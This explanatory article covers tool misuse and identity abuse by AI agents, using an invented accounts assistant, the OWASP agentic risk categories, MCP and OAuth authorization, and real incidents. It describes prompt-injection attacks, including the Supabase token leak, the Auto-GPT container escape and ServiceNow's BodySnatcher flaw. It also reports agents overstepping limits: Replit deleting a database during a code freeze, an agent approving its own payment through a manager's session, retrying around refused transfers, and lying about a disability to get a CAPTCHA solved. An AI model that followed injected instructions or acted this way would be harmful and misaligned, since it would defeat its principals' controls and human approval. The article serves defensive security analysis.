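# Tool misuse and identity abuse by AI agents

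## How agents get tools and authority

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model requests. A chatbot without tools produces only text, so it can do harm only through a person who reads the text and acts on it. An agent can send the email, change the database record or start the bank transfer itself. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, and with permissions that a person or company has given it. This arrangement can fail in two ways that often look alike from outside. Tool misuse is harmful or unintended use of a legitimate tool that the agent is allowed to use. Agent identity abuse occurs when an agent acts, or someone acts through it, under an identity or authority that should not apply to that action.

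The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. Many developers now connect agents to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. The open-source project behind the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a better measure of developers' activity than of agents in use, but both figures suggest that tool access has become routine.

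### An invented example: the accounts assistant

A company builds an accounts assistant for its finance staff. The assistant has four tools, which let it read the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, query the finance database, send email, and start payments. Staff give it tasks through a chat window.

One of them is Dana, a clerk who may view invoices but not payroll. The payroll manager uses the same assistant. To save effort, the company gave the assistant a single service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, for all four tools. Because the assistant has to serve the payroll manager as well as Dana, the account can read every table in the finance database, including salaries.

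### The loop

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to check whether the company has paid the paper supplier's March invoice, and to pay it if not. The assistant's software first combines the company's standing instructions, Dana's message and a list of available tools into the model's input. Under MCP, the list comes from a server, a program that offers tools to agents. According to the specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the tool's arguments. The server may limit the list to tools the caller is permitted to use.

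The model then writes a structured call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format that contains the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here, the call contains the name of the database query tool, the supplier's name and the month. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The software around the model reads the call, attaches the assistant's credential and sends the request to the finance database. The database runs the query and returns a result, perhaps an invoice for £2,300 with no payment against it. The software adds that result to the model's input and runs the model again, and the model writes a second call, this time to the payment tool. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer for Dana instead of a call.

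An agent's loop can continue after a tool call fails. The MCP specification recommends that software pass a tool's error message back to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and retry. This is sensible when the error is a date in the wrong format. But if a payment service rejects a transfer for exceeding a limit, the model receives the refusal in the same way, and nothing in the loop itself prevents it from trying again with two smaller transfers.

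Tool results also enter the same input as Dana's request. When the assistant opens a supplier's email, the model receives the supplier's words along with hers. This makes possible prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against its principal's wishes.

A person can review a model's tool call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Because the specification uses "should" rather than "must" for this recommendation, an assistant that pays invoices without human oversight can still conform to it.

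### The vocabulary of access control

The terms for describing who may do what in a computer system predate agents and also apply to them. A principal is the person, company or program on whose authority an action happens. Dana, her employer and the service account are all principals.

Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, as when Dana enters her password and a code from her phone. Authorization determines whether that principal may take the requested action, as when the finance database lets Dana view an invoice but not the payroll table. Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may perform that action for that human. The model's choice of a tool does not establish that permission either. They write that "the model proposes; the system must still authenticate principals" and decide on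 authorization.

A credential is a secret or token that proves an identity or carries permission. Dana's password is one, and so is the long random key in the settings of the assistant's software. That key is also a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it. A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits, such as reading invoices but not editing them.

In delegation, one principal authorizes another to act for it. Dana delegates when she tells the assistant to chase a late supplier. People leave much of what they authorize unspoken, whether they delegate to a person or an agent. "Sort out the overdue invoices" states a goal but not whether the assistant may pay anyone, how much it may pay, or whether it may write to suppliers first. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the user means and what a system can enforce, because the model infers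 the operations from the goal and there is no machine-checkable list of permitted operations.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only answers questions about invoices would get no permission to start payments. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, whose operations its developers know in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

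### How OAuth and MCP carry permission

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. It separates the program that wants access (the client), the service that holds the data (the resource server), and an authorization server, which obtains the user's approval and issues tokens. MCP uses this design, with the agent's software as the client and the tool server as the resource server.

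Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets access to a tool server. The client first calls the server without a token. The server refuses and can specify the scope it needs, such as permission to read files. The client then opens the authorization server in the user's browser, the user logs in and approves, and the authorization server issues an access token. The client attaches this bearer token to every later request. If the agent tries to write a file with a token that covers only reading, the server should refuse again and specify the missing scope, and the client can request broader permission. Permissions can therefore start small and grow as needed, but each extension depends on a person or policy making a good decision.

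The client must also name the tool server it wants each token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. One reason is to keep logs accurate. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, if a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged, the receiving service's logs may show a request from the wrong source under the wrong identity, which could mislead investigators.

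These protections apply only where developers use them. Authorization is optional in MCP, and for tool servers that run as local processes, the specification advises taking credentials from the environment, meaning the secrets supplied by the machine's own settings. A tutorial from the MCP project strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data such as email, documents and databases. That advice would apply to the accounts assistant.

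### What the receiving service can check

The payment service receives a token, an operation, an account number and an amount in the assistant's request. It can confirm that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers payments. The request does not include Dana's message, the supplier's email or anything else in the model's input.

The same request could have arisen in three ways. Dana may have asked for this payment, the model may have mistaken text in a fraudster's email for an instruction, or it may have confused two suppliers with similar names. In each case the token is valid, and the payment service cannot tell the cases apart from the request. Surapani and colleagues point out that an endpoint receiving a static API key, the simplest kind of bearer credential, cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one, or an intended call from an injected one.

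Finer scopes offer limited help because a scope that permits sending email doesn't specify the recipient, subject or task. One OAuth extension adds structured details of a particular transaction to the authorization request, which could restrict an approval to one supplier and one amount. Surapani and colleagues consider this progress but regard the larger problem as unsolved, since no existing format links a task in ordinary language, the model's chain of decisions and the final action in a way that a service can enforce.

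MCP's July 2026 version attaches more information to each request, including the name and version of the client software. The payment service could use this to recognize that the accounts assistant is calling, but the information does not include who set the task or the purpose of the request. One of the open questions Booth and colleagues list is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Even with a good way to convey it, the stated intent would still come from the same model whose judgment is in doubt.

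### Whose identity the agent uses

Companies can connect an agent to a service in three main ways, and the choice determines what the agent can reach and what an auditor can reconstruct.

The simplest way is to let the agent work inside the user's own session, for instance in a browser where Dana has already logged in. The agent then has only Dana's permissions, so it cannot open the payroll table. But the service logs every action under Dana's name, so the log doesn't show which actions were the agent's. NIST warns that when users share their credentials with an agent, the agent can impersonate them and an enterprise may struggle to tell it from a human. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), summarizing a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a body that develops identity standards, says that current systems cannot distinguish a user's action from an agent's action on the user's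 behalf. That is fair for shared passwords and borrowed browser sessions but too broad for OAuth, where the client has its own identifier, which a service can log next to the user's name.

A shared service account creates the opposite problem. The log shows that a program acted, but it lists every user's tasks under one name. Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem in chains of agents, where a tool call's credential identifies the running software but not the user, so the action is authenticated but not linked to the authorization behind it. To find out whether Dana or the payroll manager triggered a query, an auditor has to match times against the assistant's own records, if the company kept any. MCP recommends, but does not require, that client software log its tool use. The account also tends to accumulate permissions, because it needs enough for its most privileged user and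 keeps them while working for everyone else.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that each agent receive a unique, short-lived identity. Booth and colleagues want to explore linking each action to the non-human identity that performed it, and linking the agent to the specific user it serves. With both links in place, the payment log could show that the accounts assistant acted on Dana's behalf. Sometimes, though, there is no user to link to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that Security Boulevard summarized, notes that one agent may alternate between working for a user and working independently. If the accounts assistant checks the supplier mailbox every night on a timer, no clerk has asked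 for that run, and the record should not name one.

| Arrangement | Permissions that limit the agent | Name in the service's log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own session | Dana's | Dana | Whether Dana or the agent acted, unless the log also identifies the client software |
| Shared service account | Everything the account may do, for every user | The service account | Which person's task led to the action |
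| Identity of its own | Whatever the company grants that agent | The agent, plus Dana if the credential records her | Why the agent acted |

A separate identity improves the record of what an agent does, but it doesn't necessarily limit what the agent can do. A company could give the accounts assistant its own name and a new credential every hour, and still give it full access to payroll. Practice is also unsettled. The NIST draft was a call for comments on a possible project. The project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the replies, and NCCoE, the NIST center responsible, is still inviting feedback.

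The accounts assistant runs on its shared account. If Dana asks it what a colleague earns, the model can write a query against the payroll table, and the software will send it with the service account's credential. The database confirms that the account may read payroll and returns the salary. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The database log records a permitted query by the accounts assistant and does not name Dana.

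## What counts as tool misuse

Even if the company fixes the accounts assistant's permissions so that Dana's requests reach only the data she may see, the assistant can still pay the wrong supplier, email bank details to a stranger or send one payment five times. In each case the credential is valid and the service accepts the request. The harm comes from how the assistant uses a tool it is supposed to have.

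Much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security. In December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks of agents that drew on more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation".

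### From T2 to ASI02

A forerunner of this entry, "Tool Misuse", is threat T2 in a longer list that OWASP first issued in February 2025. In the December revision of that list, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), T2 covers cases where "attackers manipulate AI agents to abuse their integrated tools" with deceptive prompts or commands, while the agents stay within their authorized permissions.

ASI02 is broader. In *Agentic Security*, slides that draw on a release candidate, the Top 10's co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) summarizes it as the misuse of legitimate tools that leads to data exfiltration (moving data where it should not go), unsafe operations, manipulated output or hijacked workflows. He blames this partly on attackers and partly on agents that pick tools from natural-language tasks "without strong constraints". Snyk, a security company, lists ambiguous instructions, flawed planning, prompt injection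 and unsafe delegation among the causes in its lesson on the entry, *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*.

The two definitions therefore differ on whether misuse requires an attacker. If a fraudster's email persuades the assistant to pay a false supplier, both apply. If the assistant confuses two suppliers on its own, T2 as worded does not apply, although the company has lost the same money. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events, classifies 92 of them as safety failures that no adversary triggered. The catalog also covers physical autonomous machines, and a failure rate can't be calculated from disclosures alone. Still, a definition that requires an attacker would exclude many known failures, so the broader one is more useful.

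The underlying problem is older than AI agents. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses that includes a privilege that allows unsafe and unintended actions "even when it is assigned to the correct entity". MITRE also catalogs attack patterns, including one that depends on a system lacking adequate safeguards against the misuse of authorized actions. Agents make the problem harder to manage because developers cannot list an agent's actions in advance.

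### The three conditions

The ASI02 definition has three conditions: the tool is legitimate, the agent has permission to make the call, and the use is harmful or unintended.

A tool is legitimate if the company meant to install it and it works as described, regardless of what data passes through it. When the mailbox tool delivers a fraudster's email word for word, it has worked correctly. If the assistant then pays the fraudster, the payment is the misuse.

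A call is permitted if the credential covers the operation, so that the technical access checks accept it. If a permitted call also had to follow every company rule and fit Dana's task, almost no harmful call would count as tool misuse, because it would break a rule or exceed the task. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), an analysis of AI agents in cars, uses a looser condition, since in its version of T2 the agent "often" stays within its permissions. An agent that exceeds its permissions has a different problem, one of privilege. Dana's payroll query also fits this condition poorly, because the fault lies in whose authority the assistant used.

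The third condition is broad because a use need only be harmful or unintended to meet it. An assistant that sends a reminder to the wrong colleague has used email in an unintended way, though the mistake is minor. The condition also covers harm that a user intends, for example if Dana asks the assistant to pay an invoice that she forged. Her employer, also a principal, did not intend that payment. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) uses "tool misuse" for this kind of case, in which a user induces a customized version of ChatGPT to break OpenAI's usage rules with its tools, for example to produce violent pictures. The agent does what the user asks, so this is abuse by the user, and it needs different remedies from an agent that departs from its user's wishes.

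An auditor needs something more exact. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) offers a procedure that starts from a tool call, traces back to the decision and the context behind it, and then traces forward to the effects. It sets three tests for ASI02:

- The call's parameters carry high-risk operations.
- Untrusted context or abnormal feedback influenced the choice of tool or parameters.
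- The call caused outside effects beyond the intended scope of the original task.

Tracing backward and forward is a good idea, but the tests are too narrow if a case has to meet all of them. The confusion between two suppliers could fail the untrusted-context test because every input was genuine. A chain of ordinary-looking calls could fail the high-risk-parameters test. Requiring actual effects also excludes attempts. Kumar and colleagues handle attempts better by recording an event and marking separately whether a real party suffered harm.

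### Wrong target, excessive extent, runaway repetition

Tool misuse takes different forms depending on which part of the action is wrong. In the simplest form, the agent does the right thing to the wrong object. For example, Dana asks the assistant to pay Northgate Paper, and it pays Northgate Packaging, using the correct tool, amount and credential but the wrong payee. An attacker can also cause this kind of error deliberately. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items", and a crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them.

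Excessive extent means taking the right kind of action on too large a scale. In OWASP's example, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The accounts assistant might send a reminder meant for nine suppliers to all 1,400 addresses in the contact list. A cap on quantity helps, but the company has to set it high enough for its largest legitimate job. If the assistant must sometimes write to all 1,400 contacts, the cap won't stop it from doing so when Dana meant nine.

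Runaway repetition is harder to see in any one request, because each call may be identical to a correct one. Suppose the bank accepts a payment of £2,300 but its confirmation never arrives. The payment tool reports an error, and the model retries three times with the same result. The supplier has now received £9,200 in four payments, each with the right name and amount. OWASP treats the exhaustion of computing power and paid services as a separate threat, resource overload (T4), and again describes it as an attacker's work, although a retry loop can happen without an attacker.

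### Harmful sequences

In the remaining form of misuse, each call is acceptable on its own but the combination is not. Suppose the company gives the accounts assistant a fifth tool, which saves query results as a spreadsheet. Company rules require suppliers' bank details to stay inside the company. The assistant then makes three calls.

| Call | What a check on this call sees | Why the check allows it |
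|---|---|---|
| Query the database for suppliers' names and bank details | A read of a table that the assistant may read | Staff look up supplier records every day |
| Save the result as a spreadsheet | A new file in the assistant's folder | The month-end report needs the same tool |
| Email the spreadsheet to an outside address | A message with an attachment | Suppliers are outside the company, and the assistant writes to them all day |

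The bank details have left the company, although no check has failed. Each check takes one call and returns "allow" or "deny". If it allows the query, the export and the email separately, it must also allow them in sequence, however carefully it is configured, because its input is the same in both cases. The company could deny all outside email, but then the assistant couldn't write to suppliers. To block the sequence while still allowing each call on its own, the check also needs to take as input the earlier calls or a record of where the data came from.

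Inspecting the attachment would catch this email, but that means checking the data as well as the tool call. It also works only while the data remain recognizable. A model that has read the bank details may put them in the body of the message or include them in a summary.

The number of possible combinations grows fast as agents chain tool calls. A company that reviews and approves 12 tools one by one makes 12 decisions, but those tools can form 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs of calls and 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 ordered triples. Nobody is going to review 1,728 triples by hand, let alone the 20,736 chains of four. These counts include repeats because a repeated payment can itself be the harm. They leave out the arguments passed to each tool, so an email to a supplier and an email to a stranger count as the same step.

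The count also overstates the problem, because most triples are harmless and the prohibited ones tend to share a pattern. If three of the 12 tools can read confidential data and two can send data outside the company, only 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of source and destination matter for leaks, however many calls lie between them. The company needs software that tracks what the agent has read and checks that record when the agent sends data, rather than a list of forbidden triples. Other harms, such as a deletion that follows a failed backup, need their own rules.

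The security literature largely agrees that misuse can arise from the way agents combine tools or actions. OWASP notes that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways that bypass controls, even where each tool's interface enforces its own restrictions. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn of "unsafe action chains" in which single actions may appear harmless. Another survey, *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), reports that Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that innocent-looking tools can form dangerous chains, which do what would otherwise require a single malicious prompt.

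General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated such a sequence in 2025 with Supabase, a hosted database service that developers can connect to their coding agents through MCP. The researchers built a mock customer-support system in which customers could write support tickets and read the replies. A separate table held secret access tokens that neither customers nor support staff could read. But the developer's coding agent connected to the database with a service credential that bypasses the rules on who may see which rows.

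An attacker acting as a customer filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. Later the developer asked the agent to show the open tickets. The agent read the ticket, read the table of tokens, and wrote the tokens into the ticket's thread, where the customer could see them. The agent could read everything and write to a place that an outsider could read, and it ran with the developer's service credential rather than the customer's permissions. Reading tickets, reading a table and adding a reply are all normal work for an agent maintaining such a system. No real customer lost data, so the case proves that the sequence was feasible but not that anyone had used it.

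### Poisoned tools, excessive agency and code execution

A poisoned tool does not meet the condition of legitimacy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that places an order with correct arguments, using an ordering tool that an attacker has altered. The tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The framework distinguishes whether an action serves the user's original objective at the time of the call from whether the whole course of events still does. In this example, the order served the objective when the agent placed it, but the course of events as a whole did not. The agent used the tool properly, and better judgment about the order would not have helped. This case belongs under supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) in the Top 10.

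Real cases cross this line, and OWASP's publications classify one of them differently. In 2025 an attacker placed a destructive instruction in the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The instruction failed to work as intended. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives Amazon Q as the example of tool misuse. The revised threat list, released with the Top 10, lists the same event under supply-chain attacks. Both labels are defensible because they describe different stages. The attacker got in through the supply chain, and if the instruction had worked, the agent would have used its ordinary tools to destroy the user's files.

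An example that Sotiropoulos gives for ASI04 also blurs the line. An attacker crafts metadata that causes a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting service, to return output with suggested follow-up actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. If the attacker changed the tool, the tool is poisoned. If an unaltered tool passed on text that the attacker had stored in GitHub, the case resembles that of the mailbox tool and the fraudster's email, and the agent's next calls are tool misuse. The agent's log of calls may look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out who controlled the tool's code and description.

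Excessive agency, an older category from OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, is when a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its work requires. It was LLM06 in the 2025 edition and, according to the network security company Akamai, is LLM03 in the 2026 edition. OWASP says the category partly covers tool misuse, and that agents add to the risk because they keep memory and can delegate work to other agents.

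Tool misuse is an event, whereas excessive agency is a state that can exist without any misuse. An assistant that only summarizes invoices but can also start payments has excessive agency from the day the company installs it, even if it never pays anyone. Misuse can also occur without excessive agency. An assistant whose job is to pay suppliers needs the payment tool, but it can still pay the wrong supplier. Removing unnecessary permissions limits the damage that misuse can do, but an agent can still misuse any permission its job requires.

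Unexpected code execution (ASI05, and T11 in the threat list) is the hardest related category to separate from tool misuse, because many agents have a tool for running commands. OWASP puts an injected prompt that leads an agent to run a malicious command in a shell (the program that accepts typed commands) under tool misuse (T2) and the exploitation of AI-generated code under T11, but a single event could easily fit both descriptions.

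Tool misuse covers only what an agent does within its permissions. Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration in which Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, read a web page controlled by an attacker and ran the attacker's commands inside a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. This was tool misuse as well as code execution, because the agent was using its command tool within its permissions. The commands then exploited misconfigurations to break out of the container and run on the host machine. The agent had no permission to do that, so the escape was a breach of the container rather than tool misuse.

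### Who decides what was intended

Dana tells an AI assistant, "Sort out the overdue invoices." The assistant finds 31 and pays them all, totalling £84,000. Dana had expected a list with the disputed invoices marked. The payment tool is legitimate and the credential covers the payments, so whether this was misuse depends entirely on what someone intended.

Dana's account is the obvious evidence, but she gives it after the fact. If the payments had pleased her manager, she might have said that this was what she meant. The company's written rules are firmer evidence, but they may not cover agents or bulk payments. The developers' design is weaker evidence still. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear, the permissions too broad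 or the use of tools too loosely governed. The audit procedure above compares the effects with the "intended scope" of the original task, which is what is in dispute.

Explicit limits should come first, whoever set them. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to make no changes, and this can be judged misuse without a theory of intention. Where no explicit limit applies, a fair standard is what a competent clerk in the same job would have understood from the same instructions. This standard doesn't depend on the outcome or on anyone's later memory. It also accounts for possible consequences, because a clerk who was unsure would probably draw up a list without asking but would ask before sending £84,000.

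This test will not always give a clear answer, because two reasonable clerks may read an instruction differently and an agent serves people with different habits. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 of their 487 records because the AI's causal role is debatable, and intention is harder to establish than cause. Investigators therefore need the original instruction, the limits in force at the time and any question the agent asked, none of which appears in the payment service's log. With that evidence, they might well judge the disputed and undisputed invoices in Dana's case differently. Paying the undisputed invoices was a plausible, if rash, reading of her words, but paying the disputed ones was misuse, because a competent clerk knows that the company has not yet agreed to pay them.

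## What counts as agent identity abuse

Whether the assistant should have paid the disputed invoices depends on what Dana meant by her instruction. Her question about a colleague's salary was clear. The assistant understood it and returned the right figure, but it ran the query with the service account's permissions instead of hers.

OWASP's Top 10 covers such failures in entry ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse". According to the release-candidate wording that Sotiropoulos presents, weak scoping and dynamic delegation let attackers gain extra privileges and impersonate agents "through cached credentials, inherited roles, or unintended delegated scopes". Delegation is dynamic when agents pass tasks and permissions to each other as they work, without an administrator planning each hand-off. Sotiropoulos summarizes the problem as an agent that "inherits more authority than it should have".

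According to Adversa AI, a security company, OWASP counts an agent's persona (who it claims to be) as part of its identity, along with its keys, tokens and sessions. An attacker can therefore abuse an agent's identity by copying its name and manner, without holding any of its credentials.

### Privilege compromise and identity spoofing

ASI03 combines two threats from OWASP's longer list. In privilege compromise (T3), attackers exploit weaknesses in how a company manages permissions. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to turn on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then uses a misconfiguration to keep them. In another, an attacker uses an agent's access to several company systems to move from human resources into finance, because nothing enforces the limits of the agent's scope. In both scenarios it is clear which agent is acting, and the mistake is in what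 that agent can do.

In identity spoofing and impersonation (T9), attackers exploit authentication to pose as agents or users. OWASP's scenarios include a rogue agent that mimics a legitimate one, and an attacker who performs sensitive actions under another user's identity so that the other user gets the blame. T9 also covers the theft or misuse of a formal, lasting agent identity, such as one from Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Someone who holds such an identity can call company services directly, bypassing the agent's chat interface and its guardrails.

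In access-control terms, T9 is mainly a failure of authentication and T3 a failure of authorization. Merging them into ASI03 makes sense for agents because a bearer token carries both an identity and its permissions, so an agent that picks up another agent's token gets both. But an investigator can't tell from the label ASI03 which check failed. A company that gives every agent a verified identity has dealt with much of T9 but may not have addressed T3.

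Like T2, both older definitions are too narrow because they require an attacker. Dana may have asked about the salary in good faith, without knowing that she wasn't allowed to see payroll data.

### Inherited permissions

Suppose the company replaces its single assistant with a group of agents. A manager agent plans the month-end work and starts worker agents to do parts of it. One worker only has to match invoices with delivery notes, which requires access to the database. The simplest code gives it a copy of the manager's token. The worker attaches that token to its queries, so the database lets it do anything the manager may do. If the token covers 40 operations and the worker needs two, the worker can perform 38 that it doesn't need, and so can every other worker that receives a copy.

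The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that each agent in a chain of delegation should have narrower permissions than the one before it, but that this often fails in practice. One likely reason is that a manager agent decides on tasks as it goes, so no administrator can prepare a token for each task in advance, and giving a worker agent a copy of the manager's token is easier than requesting a new one. If the worker then makes a mistake or follows an instruction in a malicious invoice, the damage can extend to everything the manager could access.

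Authority can also spread by accident. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI03, a coding assistant uses a high-privilege GitHub token to manage the settings of code repositories. During a hand-off, the token leaks to a lower-privilege orchestration agent, which coordinates other agents. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the leaked token to make a private repository public or delete it.

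The attacker needed only to reach an agent that held the token, not to obtain the token itself. If GitHub's log identifies the caller by the token, it will show the coding assistant as the caller, even though the assistant took no part in the change. Sotiropoulos calls the orchestration agent a confused deputy, but specialists disagree about whether to classify that problem as identity abuse or tool misuse.

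### Authority that outlasts its task

An agent that keeps a credential after finishing a task can use it in the next task, possibly for someone else. SecureFlag, a security-training company, describes a user who takes over an agent session and prompts the agent to create an administrator account using credentials kept from an earlier task.

Such credentials can remain in more than one place. The software around the model may keep a login open to avoid logging in again. A secret may also have entered the model's input, for instance when a tool returned a settings file containing a key, and the software may have saved that conversation as memory. Closing the login does not remove the key from the saved conversation.

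Snyk's *Identity and privilege abuse* describes a fictional case at a health-technology company. An engineer sets up OpsBot, an agent that manages access to cloud systems and caches credentials so that long jobs run without interruption. Jake, a data scientist, has access only to DataVizBot, which analyzes data and draws charts. He uses DataVizBot to ask OpsBot for a temporary cloud role. OpsBot trusts messages from other internal agents and still holds credentials from a privileged task, so it creates the role and passes the credentials back. Jake uses them to read the human-resources database. He then asks DataVizBot what is in OpsBot's memory and receives secrets from the earlier session.

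Snyk blames both the cached credentials and the lack of any check on whether Jake was allowed to request a cloud role. Clearing OpsBot's memory would have protected the old secrets, but it might not have stopped OpsBot from creating the new role, because creating roles is part of its normal job.

A permission can also lapse while an agent is still working. At 9:00, Dana asks the assistant to correct the contact details of 300 suppliers. The software checks that she may edit supplier records, and the agent begins. At 11:00, she moves to another department and loses that permission. At 14:00, the agent is still editing because the software checked her permission only at 9:00. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". SecureFlag advises rechecking permissions at each privileged action.

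The gap exists in all software, but it matters more for an agent whose task lasts hours than for a web request that takes a second. An identity can also stop applying partway through a task. In the example, the agent, the credential and the operation are the same at 14:00 as at 9:00, but Dana no longer has the authority she delegated.

### False agents and false people

Agents that work together need a way to recognize each other. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who copies a legitimate agent's descriptor, the entry other agents use to learn what it is and does, and uses the copy to register a fake agent. The other agents accept the fake agent and send it messages about their work, which lets the attacker intercept or change privileged instructions.

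Sotiropoulos lists this example under insecure communication between agents (ASI07), because the agents do not authenticate each other. It is also identity abuse if the false agent uses its assumed name to gain access. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* mentions attackers who register personas such as "Admin Helper" to inherit trust. A name that no credential backs is more dangerous when a language model reads it, because the model may take the words "Admin Helper" as a reason to comply, while an ordinary program ignores a label it has no rule for.

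An agent can also pass for a person. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above £10,000. An agent prepares a payment of £12,000, then opens the approval page in a browser where the manager is already logged in and approves the payment itself. The rule is meant to make a second person check large payments. The payment system records the manager's approval even though the manager never checked this one.

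An agent abuses a person's identity when it acts in their name without authorization, as when injected instructions cause it to send malicious email as a user, one of OWASP's T9 scenarios. It is also abuse when an agent performs an act that counts only because a person is supposed to have performed it, such as the manager's approval. It is not abuse if Dana tells the assistant to send a reminder from her mailbox, because she has authorized the message and the supplier probably doesn't care who typed it.

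An agent can abuse identity without access to anyone's account. OWASP mentions one that falsely claimed a vision impairment to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a test used to distinguish people from programs. The agent used no stolen or borrowed credential, and such deception does not require an attacker.

### Impersonating, acting through and borrowing

The phrase "agent identity abuse" can refer to three different events, and they leave different evidence.

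| Event | Who sends the request | Whose identity the service sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone impersonates an agent | An outsider or another program | The impersonated agent's | An attacker finds an enterprise agent's long-lived token in misconfigured cloud storage and uses it |
| Someone acts through an agent | The real agent | The agent's own | Dana gets payroll data through the assistant's service account |
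| An agent uses an identity that is not its own | The real agent | Another agent's or a person's | The orchestration agent changes a repository with the coding assistant's GitHub token |

An investigator can often tell these events apart by comparing the service's log with the agent's record of its calls, if the company kept one. If the service logged a call that is missing from the agent's record, someone else probably sent it in the agent's name. If the call appears in both and the agent used its own credential, the investigator has to find out who requested the call. If the agent used someone else's credential, the investigator has to find out how the agent got it.

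One incident can involve more than one of these events. In the GitHub example, the orchestration agent used another agent's identity, and the attacker acted through the orchestration agent.

Impersonation of an agent is the hardest case to fit into a definition. An attacker who steals an agent's token can call a service directly without involving the agent, which may not even be running. OWASP still includes this in T9, which is reasonable because the service relies on the agent's identity and may log the calls as the agent's. However, the attack works the same way as with any other stolen token.

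### ServiceNow: a false user with a real agent

ServiceNow sells software for organizations' internal services, such as IT support. Its chatbot engine, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside programs such as Slack. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a stranger who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee through this route. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

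The flaw combined two mistakes. When ServiceNow opened the route to AI agents, it gave every customer's system the same fixed secret for authenticating the connection. If someone presented that secret, the software used only an email address to match them to an employee's account, then treated the rest of the conversation as the employee's.

AppOmni judged the risk from these mistakes alone to be "relatively minimal". At most, an attacker could send support staff a message in someone else's name, but would not receive the reply. The agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the customer had not deployed that agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow also supplied an example agent with a tool that could create records in any table. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator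 and used this agent to create a new account with administrator rights. He then reset the account's password and logged in.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the software accepted that confirmation from the same conversation, in which the attacker was already passing as the administrator. Human approval offers little protection if the system doesn't verify who is approving.

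Most of this failure came from ordinary security weaknesses. Relying on a shared secret and a match by email address would be a serious weakness in any software, and a conventional program that could create any record would have been dangerous behind the same weak check. AppOmni says that requiring a second factor when linking accounts would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. The agent added to the danger because it could carry out a goal in several steps and fill in details the attacker could not see, such as the new account's identifier.

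The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), shows signs of both problems. ServiceNow's description in it covers one user impersonating another, with no role for agents. But the record classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the overpowered agent better than the failed identity check. In OWASP's terms, the attacker got in through identity spoofing (T9), and poor control of privileges (T3) determined how much damage was possible.

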